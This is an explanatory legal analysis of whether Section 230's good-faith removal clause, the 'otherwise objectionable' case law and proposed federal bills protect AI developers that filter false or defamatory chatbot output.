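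The passage was dictum, meaning that it was not necessary to the decision, and courts in other parts of the country need not follow it. The judges thought it "crystal clear" that Yahoo had not developed the profiles. Yahoo relied only on the publisher clause, which defeated Barnes's negligence claim but not her claim that the company had broken a promise. The opinion left open whether Yahoo had a defense under Section 230(c)(2). In a blog post titled *Ninth Circuit Mucks Up 47 USC 230 Jurisprudence….AGAIN!?* (2009), Eric Goldman agreed with both main conclusions but complained of "gratuitous and dangerous dicta" in the opinion generally.

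Still, the passage on the removal clause was more than an aside, since the judges used it to answer an argument Barnes had made. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also has an unusually broad rule on precedent, under which a considered statement on a point relevant to the outcome can bind later panels even if the judges could have decided the case without it. The court amended the opinion in June 2009 to delete a discussion of procedure but kept the passage. It later quoted the passage in *Fyk v. Facebook* (2020), an unpublished decision that also turned on the publisher clause.

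### Liability "on account of" a restriction

In the next sentence of the *Barnes* opinion, the Ninth Circuit wrote that the removal clause shields services from liability for "actions taken to restrict access" to objectionable content, and "not for publishing or speaking". A defamation suit is about publishing. So although *Barnes* lets a company use the clause for its own content, it also suggests that the clause will not help in defamation suits, which are the cases AI companies worry about most.

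The statute's wording supports the same conclusion. It bars courts from holding a service liable "on account of" an action to restrict access to material. If a company suppresses ninety-nine false accusations and its chatbot delivers the hundredth, the victim is complaining about the one accusation that nobody restricted. On this narrow reading, the clause protects a service against people who object to a restriction, such as a user whose post was deleted or a business whose product a filter blocks.

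The words can also be read more broadly to cover any liability that a service would have avoided if it had restricted nothing. In employment law, the Supreme Court takes "on account of" to mean "because of", as it did in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), and asks whether the outcome would have been the same without the alleged cause. The Prodigy case fits this reading well, since the court treated Prodigy as the publisher of the posts it had left up because it had deleted others. If the removal clause covers only complaints about deletions, it does not address the ruling that Congress most wanted to overrule.

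That does not defeat the narrow reading, because the publisher clause alone overrules *Stratton Oakmont* whenever the content comes from someone else. But it shows that a company can be held liable for something its filter missed because it filtered at all. Henderson and colleagues need a court to accept this wider reading.

### One filter and three lawsuits

Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot often accuses accountants of stealing from clients. The company pays people to find these accusations and mark the false ones, and it adds a filter, a second program that checks each answer and blocks accusations of theft before the user sees them. Assume also that false speech counts as "otherwise objectionable", that the company acted in good faith and that such a filter restricts access to material. All three assumptions are open to dispute, but if they hold, whether the clause applies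 depends only on the words "on account of".

Suppose a company's filter misses a false answer, and its chatbot tells a bank manager that an accountant stole from clients. The accountant loses a loan and sues for defamation. The filter did not cause this injury. Without it, the bank manager would have read the same accusation, and the company would have been in the same legal position, or a worse one, since it would have taken less care. The company's liability is not "on account of" its filtering on either reading, so the removal clause is no defense. Henderson and colleagues' principle leads to the same result.

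It would be different if filtering had made the company lose another defense. Suppose the chatbot quoted an accusation from a local newspaper's website, so that the publisher clause applied, but a judge decided that the company had become a co-developer by filtering other answers. The company would then be liable only because it had filtered, much as Prodigy was, and the wider reading would protect it. Such a decision would be hard to reconcile with Roommates.com, because blocking other false accusations contributes nothing to the falsity of the quoted one. If the chatbot had invented the accusation, the publisher clause would not have applied even without the filter.

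Suppose a journalist has written an accurate book about an accountant who went to prison for theft. The company's filter cannot distinguish the real conviction from an invented one, so it blocks every answer that describes the book's subject. People who ask the chatbot for books about financial crime never hear of it. The journalist sues, claiming that the company interfered with her sales. Because she complains only about a restriction, the clause covers her claim even on the narrow reading. The book's accuracy does not necessarily matter, because the clause covers material that the service "considers" objectionable, though the journalist could reply that nobody at the company had considered her book.

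Baughman's objection would matter in this suit because the blocked description would have been the company's own text, and the company would cite *Barnes* in response. The company might not need Section 230, because an author has no general right to have a chatbot recommend a book. If the chatbot also told users that the journalist had made the story up, the clause would not cover that statement, because she would be suing over something the company had published, as the accountant did.

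**The filter's records as proof.** Now suppose the accountant wants punitive damages as well as compensation for the lost loan. Negligence is enough for compensation, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), even a private person must generally prove actual malice to get punitive damages over a matter of public concern. The accountant's lawyers obtain the company's records and find that its staff had twice marked this accusation as false and had added a rule to the filter to block it. From these records alone, they argue that the company knew the accusation was false.

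On the narrow reading, the records can be used as evidence. The company is liable for publishing the accusation, and the records only show what it knew at the time. The removal clause limits liability and contains no rule of evidence. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would not keep the records out either. It prevents a plaintiff from proving negligence or other fault by citing repairs the defendant made after an accident, and the company made its corrections before the chatbot spoke to the bank manager.

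On the wider reading, the company can reply that if it had never tried to filter false accusations, it would not have known about this one and could not owe punitive damages. Those damages would therefore be "on account of" the filtering. Henderson and colleagues want to remove this penalty, and no other part of Section 230 would do so in a case about the company's own output.

One weakness in the reply is that finding a false accusation and blocking it are separate acts, and the clause mentions only blocking. The company learned that the accusation was false when an employee marked it, before it had restricted anything. A letter of complaint from the accountant would have given it the same knowledge, and the clause plainly does not keep such a letter out of court. On the other hand, a company has to find a false accusation before it can block it, so protection for blocking would be worth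 little if the search produced the evidence used to punish the company.

A judge could admit complaints and warnings from outside the company but bar lawyers from arguing that the company must have known because it added a rule to its filter. Notes by the company's own staff would be the hardest evidence to classify. The clause does not require this compromise, but the phrase "on account of" is loose enough to permit it.

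The 2023 argument depends mainly on this use of the records. When a chatbot invents an accusation, an earlier attempt to reduce false speech is most likely to make the company lose the case by proving what it knew.

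## The case for a new rule written for AI

A court would have to resolve several unsettled questions about a law written for bulletin boards before it could protect a developer's corrections under the removal clause. Some lawyers think AI needs a new rule instead. Their proposals differ most on how to treat a company that filters carefully but whose chatbot still falsely tells a bank manager that an accountant stole from clients.

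### From the old law to a new immunity

Jess Miers has argued for both approaches. In 2023, when she worked for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, she wrote in Techdirt that the publisher clause already protects ChatGPT. She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and that it builds its answers from text other people put on the web. She compared it to a search engine that excerpts websites. A company would lose protection if it hard-coded unlawful answers into its chatbot. She also warned that without immunity, companies might stop building guardrails, because guardrails are never complete and plaintiffs could bait a chatbot into libel and then sue. Her reading would protect the developer from the accountant's lawsuit whether or not it had been careful.

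When a reader asked about output that does not remix anything already on the internet, Miers replied in the comments that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that she preferred to treat the user who writes the prompt as the content's creator. That approach works for someone who asks for a made-up scandal, but it works badly for a bank manager who typed only a name and a neutral question.

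Miers, who by January 2026 was a law professor at the University of Akron, told Reason that developers at least partly create what their chatbots write and so fall outside Section 230. "My view is that we'll eventually need a new kind of immunity," she said, one designed for output that developers and users produce together, but she did not set out its terms. Her remark about users who deliberately get around reasonable safeguards suggests one condition, though that condition would not settle the accountant's case. Reason would rather let courts work out the details case by case, since liability may depend on the type of product, the prompt and the guardrails.

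### A safe harbor for best practices

Henderson and colleagues offered a more developed proposal in 2023, in the same article as their argument about the removal clause. They would abolish defamation law's state-of-mind requirements for AI-generated speech, because it makes no sense to ask what a model intended. They would replace them with an objective test that imposes liability for false speech only if the system "was not designed using standard practices intended to mitigate that risk". They reject strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was, because it could shut down the industry. Under their proposed safe harbor, a company that followed recognized best practices could not be held liable even if a falsehood got through.

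Henderson and colleagues give several examples of what those practices might include. A search engine should not rely on a purely generative model when it claims to identify things on the internet. On sensitive subjects, developers might have to use human feedback or direct quotation, add warnings, or restrict what a model says. A company that learns of a persistent error might have to correct it under a notice-and-takedown procedure. Henderson and colleagues think such a procedure would need careful design, because chatbots usually compose a new answer each time, so there may be nothing to take down, and because people could use false complaints to suppress true information about themselves.

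Under this rule, the accountant would lose against a company that had followed the practices and win against one that had not. The company's records of its corrections would also pose much less legal risk to it, because the case would no longer turn on what its staff knew about an accusation, and the records would help show that it had used human feedback properly. The rule addresses the incentive problem more directly than the removal clause does, because a judge would not have to decide whether liability was "on account of" filtering.

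The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment. The actual malice rule is based on it, so Congress cannot repeal the rule for politicians and celebrities. Henderson and colleagues reply that the constitutional limits on defamation seem less relevant to AI, which has no state of mind. But they doubt that courts will deny AI output First Amendment protection altogether. The people who run an AI company also do have states of mind. The objective test is easier to defend for private plaintiffs such as the accountant, who can already recover compensation by proving negligence.

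Someone would also have to write the list of practices and keep it current. If the standard were based on what companies already do, an industry that did very little checking would have very few obligations. Henderson and colleagues mention two ways to give this job to officials. An agency could write the rules, or officials could certify a system's safeguards before release, along the lines of European regulation.

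### Immunity until someone complains

Spence Purnell, a technology fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would start from the opposite presumption. In the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), he argues that AI companies should normally count as intermediaries and keep the protection of Section 230. A company would lose it only if five conditions were all met:

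1. The model invented a specific factual claim that cannot reasonably be traced to any source.
2. The user did not ask for the claim or plant it in the prompt.
3. The company received a notice that identified the exact prompt and output and explained why the claim was false and defamatory.
4. The claim caused actual harm to someone's reputation or finances.
5. The company then failed to remove, correct or otherwise mitigate the falsehood within a reasonable time, given its scale and what was technically feasible.

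Purnell, who credits Eugene Volokh with much of this list, presents it as something that might fit current law, not as a new regulatory regime. It fits poorly, because the statute's definition of an information content provider does not depend on whether anyone has complained. Congress would probably have to amend the statute.

The careful developer would not be liable when its chatbot first accused the accountant, because nobody had yet sent a notice, but neither would a developer that had never tried to correct its model. Purnell's conditions remove the penalty for filtering, since a falsehood that the company's own staff found would not count as a notice from outside. However, they reward filtering only after a complaint arrives, when the accountant may already have lost the loan. The accountant may also be unable to write a valid notice, because only the bank manager and the company have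 seen the prompt and the answer.

Purnell worries more about making lawsuits too easy. Users could engineer prompts to sue over the answers, and companies might respond by making their models refuse too many requests. He also expects the problem to shrink as models rely more on sources and less on guesswork, and he thinks a heavy liability regime could outlast the need for it. He concedes that courts would have to decide difficult questions, such as what counts as asking for a falsehood and how quickly a small laboratory must act.

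### Duties that grow with the company

Cistulli is mainly concerned about start-ups. She cites estimates that a company spends $15,000 to $80,000 on a motion to dismiss and from $100,000 to more than $500,000 if a case goes through discovery and trial. OpenAI can afford that, but a new company may have to settle even a weak case.

Her proposed federal framework would base a company's duties on the risk of its AI system, as the European Union's AI Act does, and on the company's capacity, meaning its size, resources, reach and role in building or deploying the system. US Small Business Administration standards would determine which companies count as small. A start-up could test a product on real users for perhaps twelve to eighteen months in a "sandbox", a supervised program with lighter rules, if it checked for bias, told users about the system and gave them a way to seek redress.

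A good-faith provision would apply to companies of every size and require them to take reasonable precautions. Cistulli defines these as risk assessments, appropriate safeguards, human oversight and regular reviews, all documented. This standard has little in common with good faith in Section 230, which concerns a decision to restrict particular material. A company that skipped its risk assessments or hid how its system made decisions would face stricter liability. A small company that sincerely followed good practice would not be "unfairly targeted" for unintended harm.

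Cistulli does not say whether good faith would defeat a private defamation suit or only make a regulator more lenient, so it is unclear whether the accountant could win. If good faith were a complete defense, a start-up might escape liability with precautions that would be inadequate at Google, even though the accountant would lose the same loan in both cases. A defense based on reasonable precautions also might not save much in legal fees, since a judge usually needs evidence to decide what was reasonable.

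The existing law may also be getting more expensive to use. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, called this "a huge deal" because, in his view, the law's main benefit is that it gets bad cases dismissed early. Congress could specify in a new statute which kind of protection it provides.

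### Refusing immunity

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023 to reduce AI companies' legal protection. The bill would let Americans harmed by generative AI sue the companies in federal or state court, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Senator Hawley's office. Blumenthal said that companies should take responsibility for their business decisions as they develop products, "without any Section 230 legal shield". His argument is stronger against protecting AI companies than against protecting Facebook, because an AI company decides how to train its model and when to release it, whereas Facebook's users write their own posts.

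The bill is narrower than Blumenthal's description. Its text provides that nothing in Section 230 "(other than subsection (c)(2)(A))" limits a claim involving generative AI. For those claims, the bill would therefore take away the publisher clause and the filtering-tools clause but keep subsection (c)(2)(A), the good-faith removal clause that Henderson and colleagues rely on. A company sued by the accountant could still make the same argument, but it would have no other argument under Section 230. Beyond that, a careful developer would have to rely on ordinary defamation law, where its care would help it defend against a negligence claim.

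Critics objected mostly to the bill's breadth. It covers any claim whose underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by an online service. Its definition of generative AI, as reproduced by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, includes any system that can produce new text, images or other media from prompts or other data that a person provides. Chamber of Progress' *AI Bill Fails Unanimous Consent Vote in Senate* (2023) warned that the bill would create liability for autocorrect, grammar checkers and photo-editing tools. TechFreedom organized a letter against the bill, which the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The signers called the bill a threat to content moderation, free expression and innovation.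 The exception for the removal clause partly answers the concern about moderation, since a platform that used generative AI to take down posts could still defend those removals. However, the publisher clause might not protect the platform for posts that the AI left up.

In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected, as the Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reports.

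### The Justice Department's rewrite of the removal clause

The Hawley bill would leave the wording of the removal clause alone, but in 2020 the Justice Department proposed to rewrite it. In a cover letter to its draft bill, the department complained that platforms used "otherwise objectionable" as a "blank check" to take down anything they wanted. Although the department was thinking of social media companies, not chatbots, some of its changes would have decided much of the AI dispute.

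The U.S. Department of Justice varied the wording of its proposed replacement for "otherwise objectionable". The summary of its June report used "unlawful" and "promotes terrorism", while the detailed discussion referred to material that the service believes in good faith "violates federal law or promotes violence or terrorism". Defamation is a matter of state law, so under the detailed version an AI developer that filtered out false accusations of theft would usually get no protection for doing so. The draft bill of September 2020, which the department's *Section by Section* explains, used "unlawful" without the word "federal" and added violent extremism and self-harm. That version could cover a defamatory accusation but not most of the falsehoods developers try to remove, such as a wrong date or an invented book, because these are lawful.

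The draft would also have required an "objectively reasonable belief" that the material fell into a listed category, whereas the present clause covers material that the service itself considers objectionable. An employee who checked an accusation against court records and found it false might well have such a belief, but a filter that blocked every accusation of theft, true or false, would be much harder to defend.

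The department's September definition of good faith required a service to publish specific moderation rules and follow them. The service could not act on a pretext or deliberately treat similar material differently. It also had to notify whoever provided the content and give them a chance to respond, with exceptions for matters such as crime and imminent harm. A developer could publish a rule against false accusations, and a filter that missed one by accident would not be treating it differently on purpose. The duty to notify makes little sense when the company's own model wrote the words. A court might excuse a developer from that duty, or might take it as a sign that the clause covers only other people's content.

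Another provision would have confirmed that moderating in good faith does not by itself make a service the publisher of everything else it carries. The June report referred to "all other content", but the September explanation narrowed this to "third-party content". The provision might therefore help a chatbot that quotes a newspaper, but not one that invents an accusation.

Congress did not enact the department's draft, but Representative Harriet Hageman, a Republican, is pursuing the same idea. She wants to replace "otherwise objectionable" with "unlawful". Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* objects that platforms could then face liability for removing material that is "lawful-but-awful". A developer that suppressed harmless errors could face liability too, though few people would have grounds to sue because an error was left out.

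### Bills in the current Congress

Several bills in the 2025–26 Congress would repeal all of Section 230, including the removal clause. The U.S. Congress' *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has ten sponsors from both parties, including Hawley and Blumenthal. It would take effect two years after enactment, and in 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Kids Online* described it as still awaiting consideration. A House bill, H.R. 6746, would end Section 230 on 31 December 2026, but Congress Docket's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* lists no action since the bill went to committee in December 2025. The Office of Representative Patronis' *PROTECT Act* (2026) would also repeal the section. Repeal would leave the careful developer subject to state defamation law, with no federal argument against using its corrections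 as evidence.

The Deepfake Liability Act would change the definition of an information content provider to include someone who creates content through "the use of a generative model". The Office of Representative Auchincloss (2025), who is one of the bill's two sponsors, says this would make clear that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content. The wording is less clear than that, because the person who types a prompt also uses a generative model. The new definition also would not settle whether the removal clause covers a model's own output. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 1 December 2025 (GovInfo, *Deepfake Liability Act*, 2025).

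Two other proposals deal with AI developers directly. A bill text from Senator Blackburn's office would repeal Section 230 and impose a duty of care on chatbot developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would create a safe harbor for developers that publish technical information about their models. The safe harbor would cover errors made while professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, so it would probably not apply to a bank manager checking a loan applicant.

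The Senate Commerce Committee heard testimony in March 2026 on changing Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026). Other kinds of AI bills have also stalled. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that three prominent Senate proposals on AI safety had no timetable for a vote, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

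## Whether false speech is "otherwise objectionable"

An AI developer that relies on the removal clause has to fit false speech into the clause's list of obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable" material. An invented theft conviction is not obscene or violent. It might count as harassing, but a developer sued by the accountant would mostly depend on the words "otherwise objectionable".

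Some lawyers read "otherwise objectionable" broadly, to cover anything the provider sincerely objects to, including falsehoods. Others read it narrowly, to cover only material similar to what the statute lists, and a statement does not resemble pornography or harassment just because it is untrue. Eugene Volokh held the broad view until 2021, when his fellow law professor Adam Candeub persuaded him to abandon it.

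### What "considers" settles

Volokh originally inferred that Congress had left companies to decide what is "otherwise objectionable". He gave his reasons in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Platform Immunity and "Platform Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material"*, a post about social media companies that delete their users' posts. The clause covers material that the provider "considers" objectionable, so a judge does not have to agree. The listed categories differ in kind, which makes it hard to limit the catch-all to similar material. Congress also left "excessively violent", "harassing" and "otherwise objectionable" undefined, and unlike "lewd", they had no settled legal meaning.

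He applied this to falsehoods, arguing that a provider could object in good faith to what it saw as a "dangerous hoax" or, more broadly, as "fake news." He asked readers to think of something they found especially immoral, or false and dangerous, and consider whether they would honestly call it objectionable.

An AI developer could quote all of this, but the rest of the post would not help it. Volokh also wrote that the clause deals with lawsuits over wrongful blocking or deletion, not liability for material that a service leaves up. So even when he read "otherwise objectionable" broadly, a developer could not, on his view, have used the clause against the accountant.

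The argument from "considers" is also weaker than it looks. The word establishes whose opinion counts, but not what that opinion must be about. Suppose a hotel's rules let the manager turn away any guest he considers "drunk, violent or otherwise undesirable". The manager decides who is drunk. But whether he may turn away a guest for bad spelling depends on what "undesirable" means in the rules, however sincerely he objects to bad spelling.

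### Zango and Enigma

The leading cases on "otherwise objectionable" concern companies that sell software for blocking other software. They arose under the filtering-tools clause, which takes its list of material from the removal clause, so what judges say about the phrase under one clause matters for the other.

Zango gave people free videos, games and music if they installed its programs and accepted advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky's security software classified the programs as adware. Zango alleged that the software disabled its toolbar, showed users constant warnings and blocked new installations even when users clicked "Allow". It sued for interference with its business and lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). The court held that Kaspersky provided an interactive computer service, because its customers' programs connected to its update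 servers, and that it had given those customers the technical means to restrict access to material Kaspersky found objectionable.

The appeals court did not decide what a company may find objectionable. Zango had argued in the trial court that its software did not qualify, but on appeal it raised the point only in its reply brief, which was too late. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about where "otherwise objectionable," which he called an "unbounded catchall phrase," might lead. He imagined a web browser that secretly removed from search results any site that criticized the browser's maker or favored its competitors. Users unaware of the blocking would have no reason to switch browsers. Fisher thought it very unlikely that Congress wanted to grant immunity for that, but he left it to Congress to set a limit or to a later litigant to argue for one.

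Enigma Software and Malwarebytes had sold competing security programs for eight years without flagging each other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users did not seem to like, and its software began quarantining Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes was trying to take its customers. The trial judge dismissed the case because he understood *Zango* to let a security company block whatever it chose.

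In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit reversed the district judge by two votes to one. The majority held that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a provider "finds objectionable for anticompetitive reasons". The filtering-tools clause does not mention good faith, so the majority could not rule that Malwarebytes might have acted in bad faith, and instead read the limit into the phrase itself. This is a little odd, because the same program can be objectionable or not depending on why a company blocked it. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson, dissenting, found nothing in the text that treats competitors differently. She thought the majority's real complaint was that Congress had written the statute too broadly, and that judges had no authority to correct that.

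For AI developers, the more useful part of *Enigma* is the majority's rejection of a narrow reading of "otherwise objectionable". Enigma argued that the phrase covered only sexual or violent material under *ejusdem generis*, the rule that a general word ending a list covers only things like those listed. The judges replied that the listed categories "vary greatly", since lewd material is not necessarily similar to violent or harassing material. They thought Congress more likely meant the phrase to cover unwanted content that it could not identify in the 1990s. A chatbot's invented crimes fit that description fairly well. The judges added that even if the rule applied, spam and malicious software were close enough to harassment to qualify.

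But the *Enigma* judges did not adopt the broad reading. They wrote that providers lack "unfettered discretion" to call content objectionable, and they declined to decide exactly how "otherwise objectionable" relates to the rest of the statute's list. A developer can cite *Enigma* to argue that the phrase is not limited to sex and violence, but not to argue that it covers every falsehood.

Tushnet (2020) noted in the blog post *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* that the majority also amended its opinion to remove a sweeping passage saying a company could not block content because of who provided it. That change matters for chatbots that search the web, since a developer may want to exclude a website that regularly publishes hoaxes rather than check each of its pages.

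The Supreme Court declined to hear Enigma's lawsuit against Malwarebytes, and Malwarebytes won in the trial court in August 2021 without using Section 230 (Goldman 2021, *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma's Lawsuit Without Section 230's Help*). The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision too in June 2023 (Goldman, *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*).

### The argument for a narrow reading

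Candeub and Volokh (2021) argue in *Interpreting § 230(c)(2)* that the removal clause does not override a state law that forbids platforms to discriminate among users by viewpoint. They do not discuss AI and mention false statements only in passing, but their reasoning would exclude from the clause most of the false output that developers try to prevent. Volokh explained his change of mind when he posted the draft on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *Interpreting 47 U.S.C. § 230(c)(2)*.

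They begin with *ejusdem generis*, which the Supreme Court often applies. A federal arbitration law exempts the employment contracts of "seamen, railroad employees, or any other class of workers" engaged in interstate commerce. Taken alone, "any other class of workers" could include hotel staff or telephone salespeople. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the Court limited it to transportation workers because seamen and railroad employees both work in transportation. By the same method, "otherwise objectionable" should mean objectionable in ways similar to those listed.

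The method works only if the listed terms have something in common, and the *Enigma* judges could not see what it was. Candeub and Volokh infer from the surrounding law that the terms all describe speech Congress had long thought it could regulate when it traveled by telephone, broadcast or cable. Section 230 began as section 509 of the Communications Decency Act, whose title in the larger telecommunications bill was "Obscenity and Violence". Section 502 of the Act dealt with obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy and harassing communications, and section 551 with violent and sexual television programs. Congress had regulated obscene and harassing telephone calls since 1968 and obscenity on cable television since 1984, and the Federal Communications Commission had published a report on violent and indecent broadcasts in 1975.

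The catch-all would then include other material covered by the same Act. Candeub and Volokh's suggested examples are anonymous threats, repeated unwanted messages, nudity that is not lewd, and attempts to entice minors into sexual acts. The catch-all would not include political speech, because section 551, which provided for television ratings, expressly ruled out ratings based on "political or religious content".

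They also argue that the broad reading makes most of the list pointless. If Congress had wanted to protect the removal of anything a provider finds objectionable, it could have written "objectionable" and left out the six terms before it. They compare this to *Yates v. United States* (2015), in which a fisherman had thrown illegally caught fish overboard to hide them from inspectors. A federal law forbade destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. Five justices held that the law did not cover fish, even though fish are tangible, partly because such a broad reading would have made "record" and "document" redundant.

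The publisher clause, by contrast, has no list of subjects. In the House debate of August 1995, the members who discussed the substance of the amendment talked about what children might see. From all this evidence, the version on The Volokh Conspiracy concludes that section 230(c)(2) gives no immunity for removing "political opinions or factual assertions about elections or epidemics".

Candeub and Volokh stress that platforms would remain free to delete such material. Platforms would lose only a federal defense, which matters when another law makes the deletion unlawful. Fedder (2022), in *Whose Interpretation Is It Anyway?*, also relies on *ejusdem generis* and would limit the phrase to content "substantially similar" to the listed terms.

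### Whether false speech shares the common link

Henderson and colleagues answer Candeub and Volokh in a footnote. They say that the text does not limit "otherwise objectionable" to speech that telecommunications law regulated, and that in any event defamation "could be regulated in telecommunications", just as it was elsewhere.

The point about defamation is stronger than its single sentence suggests, because Congress had regulated some kinds of false speech in electronic media long before 1996. The Communications Act of 1934 forbids knowingly transmitting a false distress signal, and a 1952 law punishes fraud by wire, radio or television. If the common link is speech that Congress thought it could regulate in electronic media, at least some lies qualify. But Candeub and Volokh also tie the link to the Communications Decency Act, and nothing in that Act's table of contents concerns false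 statements, so defamation meets only the looser part of their test.

It is doubtful that the stricter half belongs in the statute. Nobody could find it by reading the clause alone, and Congress could have written "or otherwise covered by this title" if it had meant that. It also fits poorly with the Prodigy case, which provoked the law. Prodigy's staff could delete posts as "off topic" or "bad advice", neither of which the Communications Decency Act regulated. Candeub and Volokh's reading would therefore leave some of Prodigy's ordinary deletions unprotected, even though Congress wrote the clause with Prodigy in mind.

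But the Supreme Court has since given the narrow reading some support. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), it interpreted a criminal law against anyone who destroys a document to keep it out of an official proceeding or who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" the proceeding. Prosecutors had used the second part against people who entered the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Court limited that part to interference with evidence such as documents and other objects, because the words before it concerned those things. So the words before a catch-all phrase can limit it even when it begins with "otherwise". *Fischer* was an easier case for the rule, though, because everything in the earlier part plainly concerned evidence.

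Candeub and Volokh cite another possible common link, from a 2014 article by Nicholas Conlon, who proposed that all the listed kinds of material make a service worse for its users. He meant specifically content that parents think harmful to children and content that intrudes on people who do not want it. Inventing facts makes a chatbot worse, which would seem to help a developer, but a false answer is hard to describe as an intrusion, because the user asked for an answer and may have no idea that it is false.

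### Fake coins, fake views and vaccine claims

Trial judges have ruled several times on the removal of material that was deceptive rather than indecent, and companies that relied on "otherwise objectionable" have usually lost on that point. In *National Numismatic Certification v. eBay* (2008), eBay claimed immunity for restricting auctions of coins that might be counterfeit. A federal judge in Florida found it "difficult to accept" that Congress meant "objectionable" to include such auctions, given that the preceding words concern pornography, violence and harassment. Later that year, a California judge relied on this ruling in *Goddard v. Google*. The judge held that Google's rules requiring certain advertisers to disclose their prices and explain how to cancel concerned "business norms of fair play and transparency", which the clause does not cover.

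*Song Fi v. Google* (2015) is the best known of these cases. YouTube had removed the music video "Luv ya" because, it said, someone had artificially inflated the view count. According to Brannon and Holmes, the judge accepted that "objectionable" could ordinarily mean anything a provider finds undesirable. But she concluded from the law's context, history and purpose that Congress was concerned with "potentially offensive materials", and an inflated view count, though a problem for YouTube, was not offensive.

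In *Sherman v. Yahoo* (2014), which had less to do with deception, a man sued over an unsolicited text message from Yahoo's messaging service. Yahoo invoked Section 230, but the judge refused to read "otherwise objectionable" as broadly as Yahoo needed. The Ninth Circuit later cited both *Sherman* and *Song Fi* in *Enigma*, where it described as "persuasive" the decisions that recognize limits on the phrase.

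These rulings are a serious problem for Henderson and colleagues, who do not discuss them. A counterfeit coin and an inflated view count are both misrepresentations, but the judges did not think that was enough to make them "otherwise objectionable." A developer could reply that neither case involved a damaging statement about a person. Most people would call a false accusation of theft offensive, but few would say that of an inflated view count.

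Courts have ruled the other way on medical misinformation. In *Word of God Fellowship v. Vimeo* (2022), a religious broadcaster sued after Vimeo removed its videos linking vaccines to autism. A New York appeals court rejected the narrow reading because the listed categories differ so much. It held that vaccine misinformation "may be 'otherwise objectionable'" and that providers may remove it. Candeub and Volokh had written nearly the opposite about epidemics a year earlier. In *Berenson v. Twitter* (2022), a federal judge in California dismissed most of the claims of Alex Berenson, a writer whom Twitter had banned over his posts about Covid-19 vaccines. Brannon and Holmes list the case among those in which companies successfully relied on Section 230(c)(2).

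Judges have given the phrase little attention since then. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, from January 2026, covered about thirty rulings, most of them from 2025, and none depended on what "otherwise objectionable" means. Platforms rarely need the phrase. In *Sosa v. AT&T*, decided in December 2025, a user complained that YouTube had taken down his video, and the judge ruled for YouTube because that was a publisher's decision. An AI developer cannot count on the same argument when its own model produced the words, so a court may have to interpret the phrase in a chatbot case with few recent decisions to guide it.

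### Three false answers

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to stop producing three kinds of false answer: that a named man committed rape, that a scientist was born in 1962 when she was born in 1964, and that a common vaccine causes infertility. Suppose also that the developer acts in good faith and that its method counts as restricting access.

**The rape accusation** is the easiest case for the developer. It plainly qualifies on the broad reading, and it would also pass the *Song Fi* test, since it is offensive by almost anyone's standards. The developer has an argument even on the narrow reading, because "considers" applies to the listed terms as well as to the catch-all. A developer that honestly considered the answer filthy or harassing might therefore not need "otherwise objectionable" at all.

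That argument has two weaknesses. The harassment provisions in the 1996 Act concerned calls and messages meant to harass their recipients, whereas the accused man may never see what the chatbot told someone else. And a developer that lets its chatbot describe real rape convictions and blocks only invented ones is objecting to falsehood rather than to sexual content. A judge who took the narrow reading seriously might therefore protect a crude filter that blocked every allegation of rape, including true reports about dangerous people, but not a careful one that blocked only false allegations.

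The accountant's case is harder for the developer than this one because an accusation of theft contains nothing sexual or violent. On the narrow reading, the developer could rely only on the term "harassing".

**The wrong date of birth** qualifies only on the broad reading, and only if the developer actually objects to small errors. Courts have sometimes looked at a company's policies to see what it considers objectionable, so a published rule against factual mistakes would help. Under *Song Fi*, the date would probably not qualify, because it is undesirable but not offensive. This seldom matters, because people seldom sue over a wrong birthday. A wrong date can do real damage if it leads a chatbot to confuse someone with a convicted criminal of the same name, but the developer would then be objecting to the accusation, not the date.

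The two readings differ most on the claim about vaccines and infertility. Candeub and Volokh exclude it almost by name, while the New York court in the Vimeo case would let a provider treat it as objectionable. The drawback of this broad reading is that it depends on the provider's own opinion, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly believed a warning about a side effect to be false could suppress it and still claim the clause's protection. On the narrow reading, the developer would have no immunity for blocking either the warning or the infertility claim.

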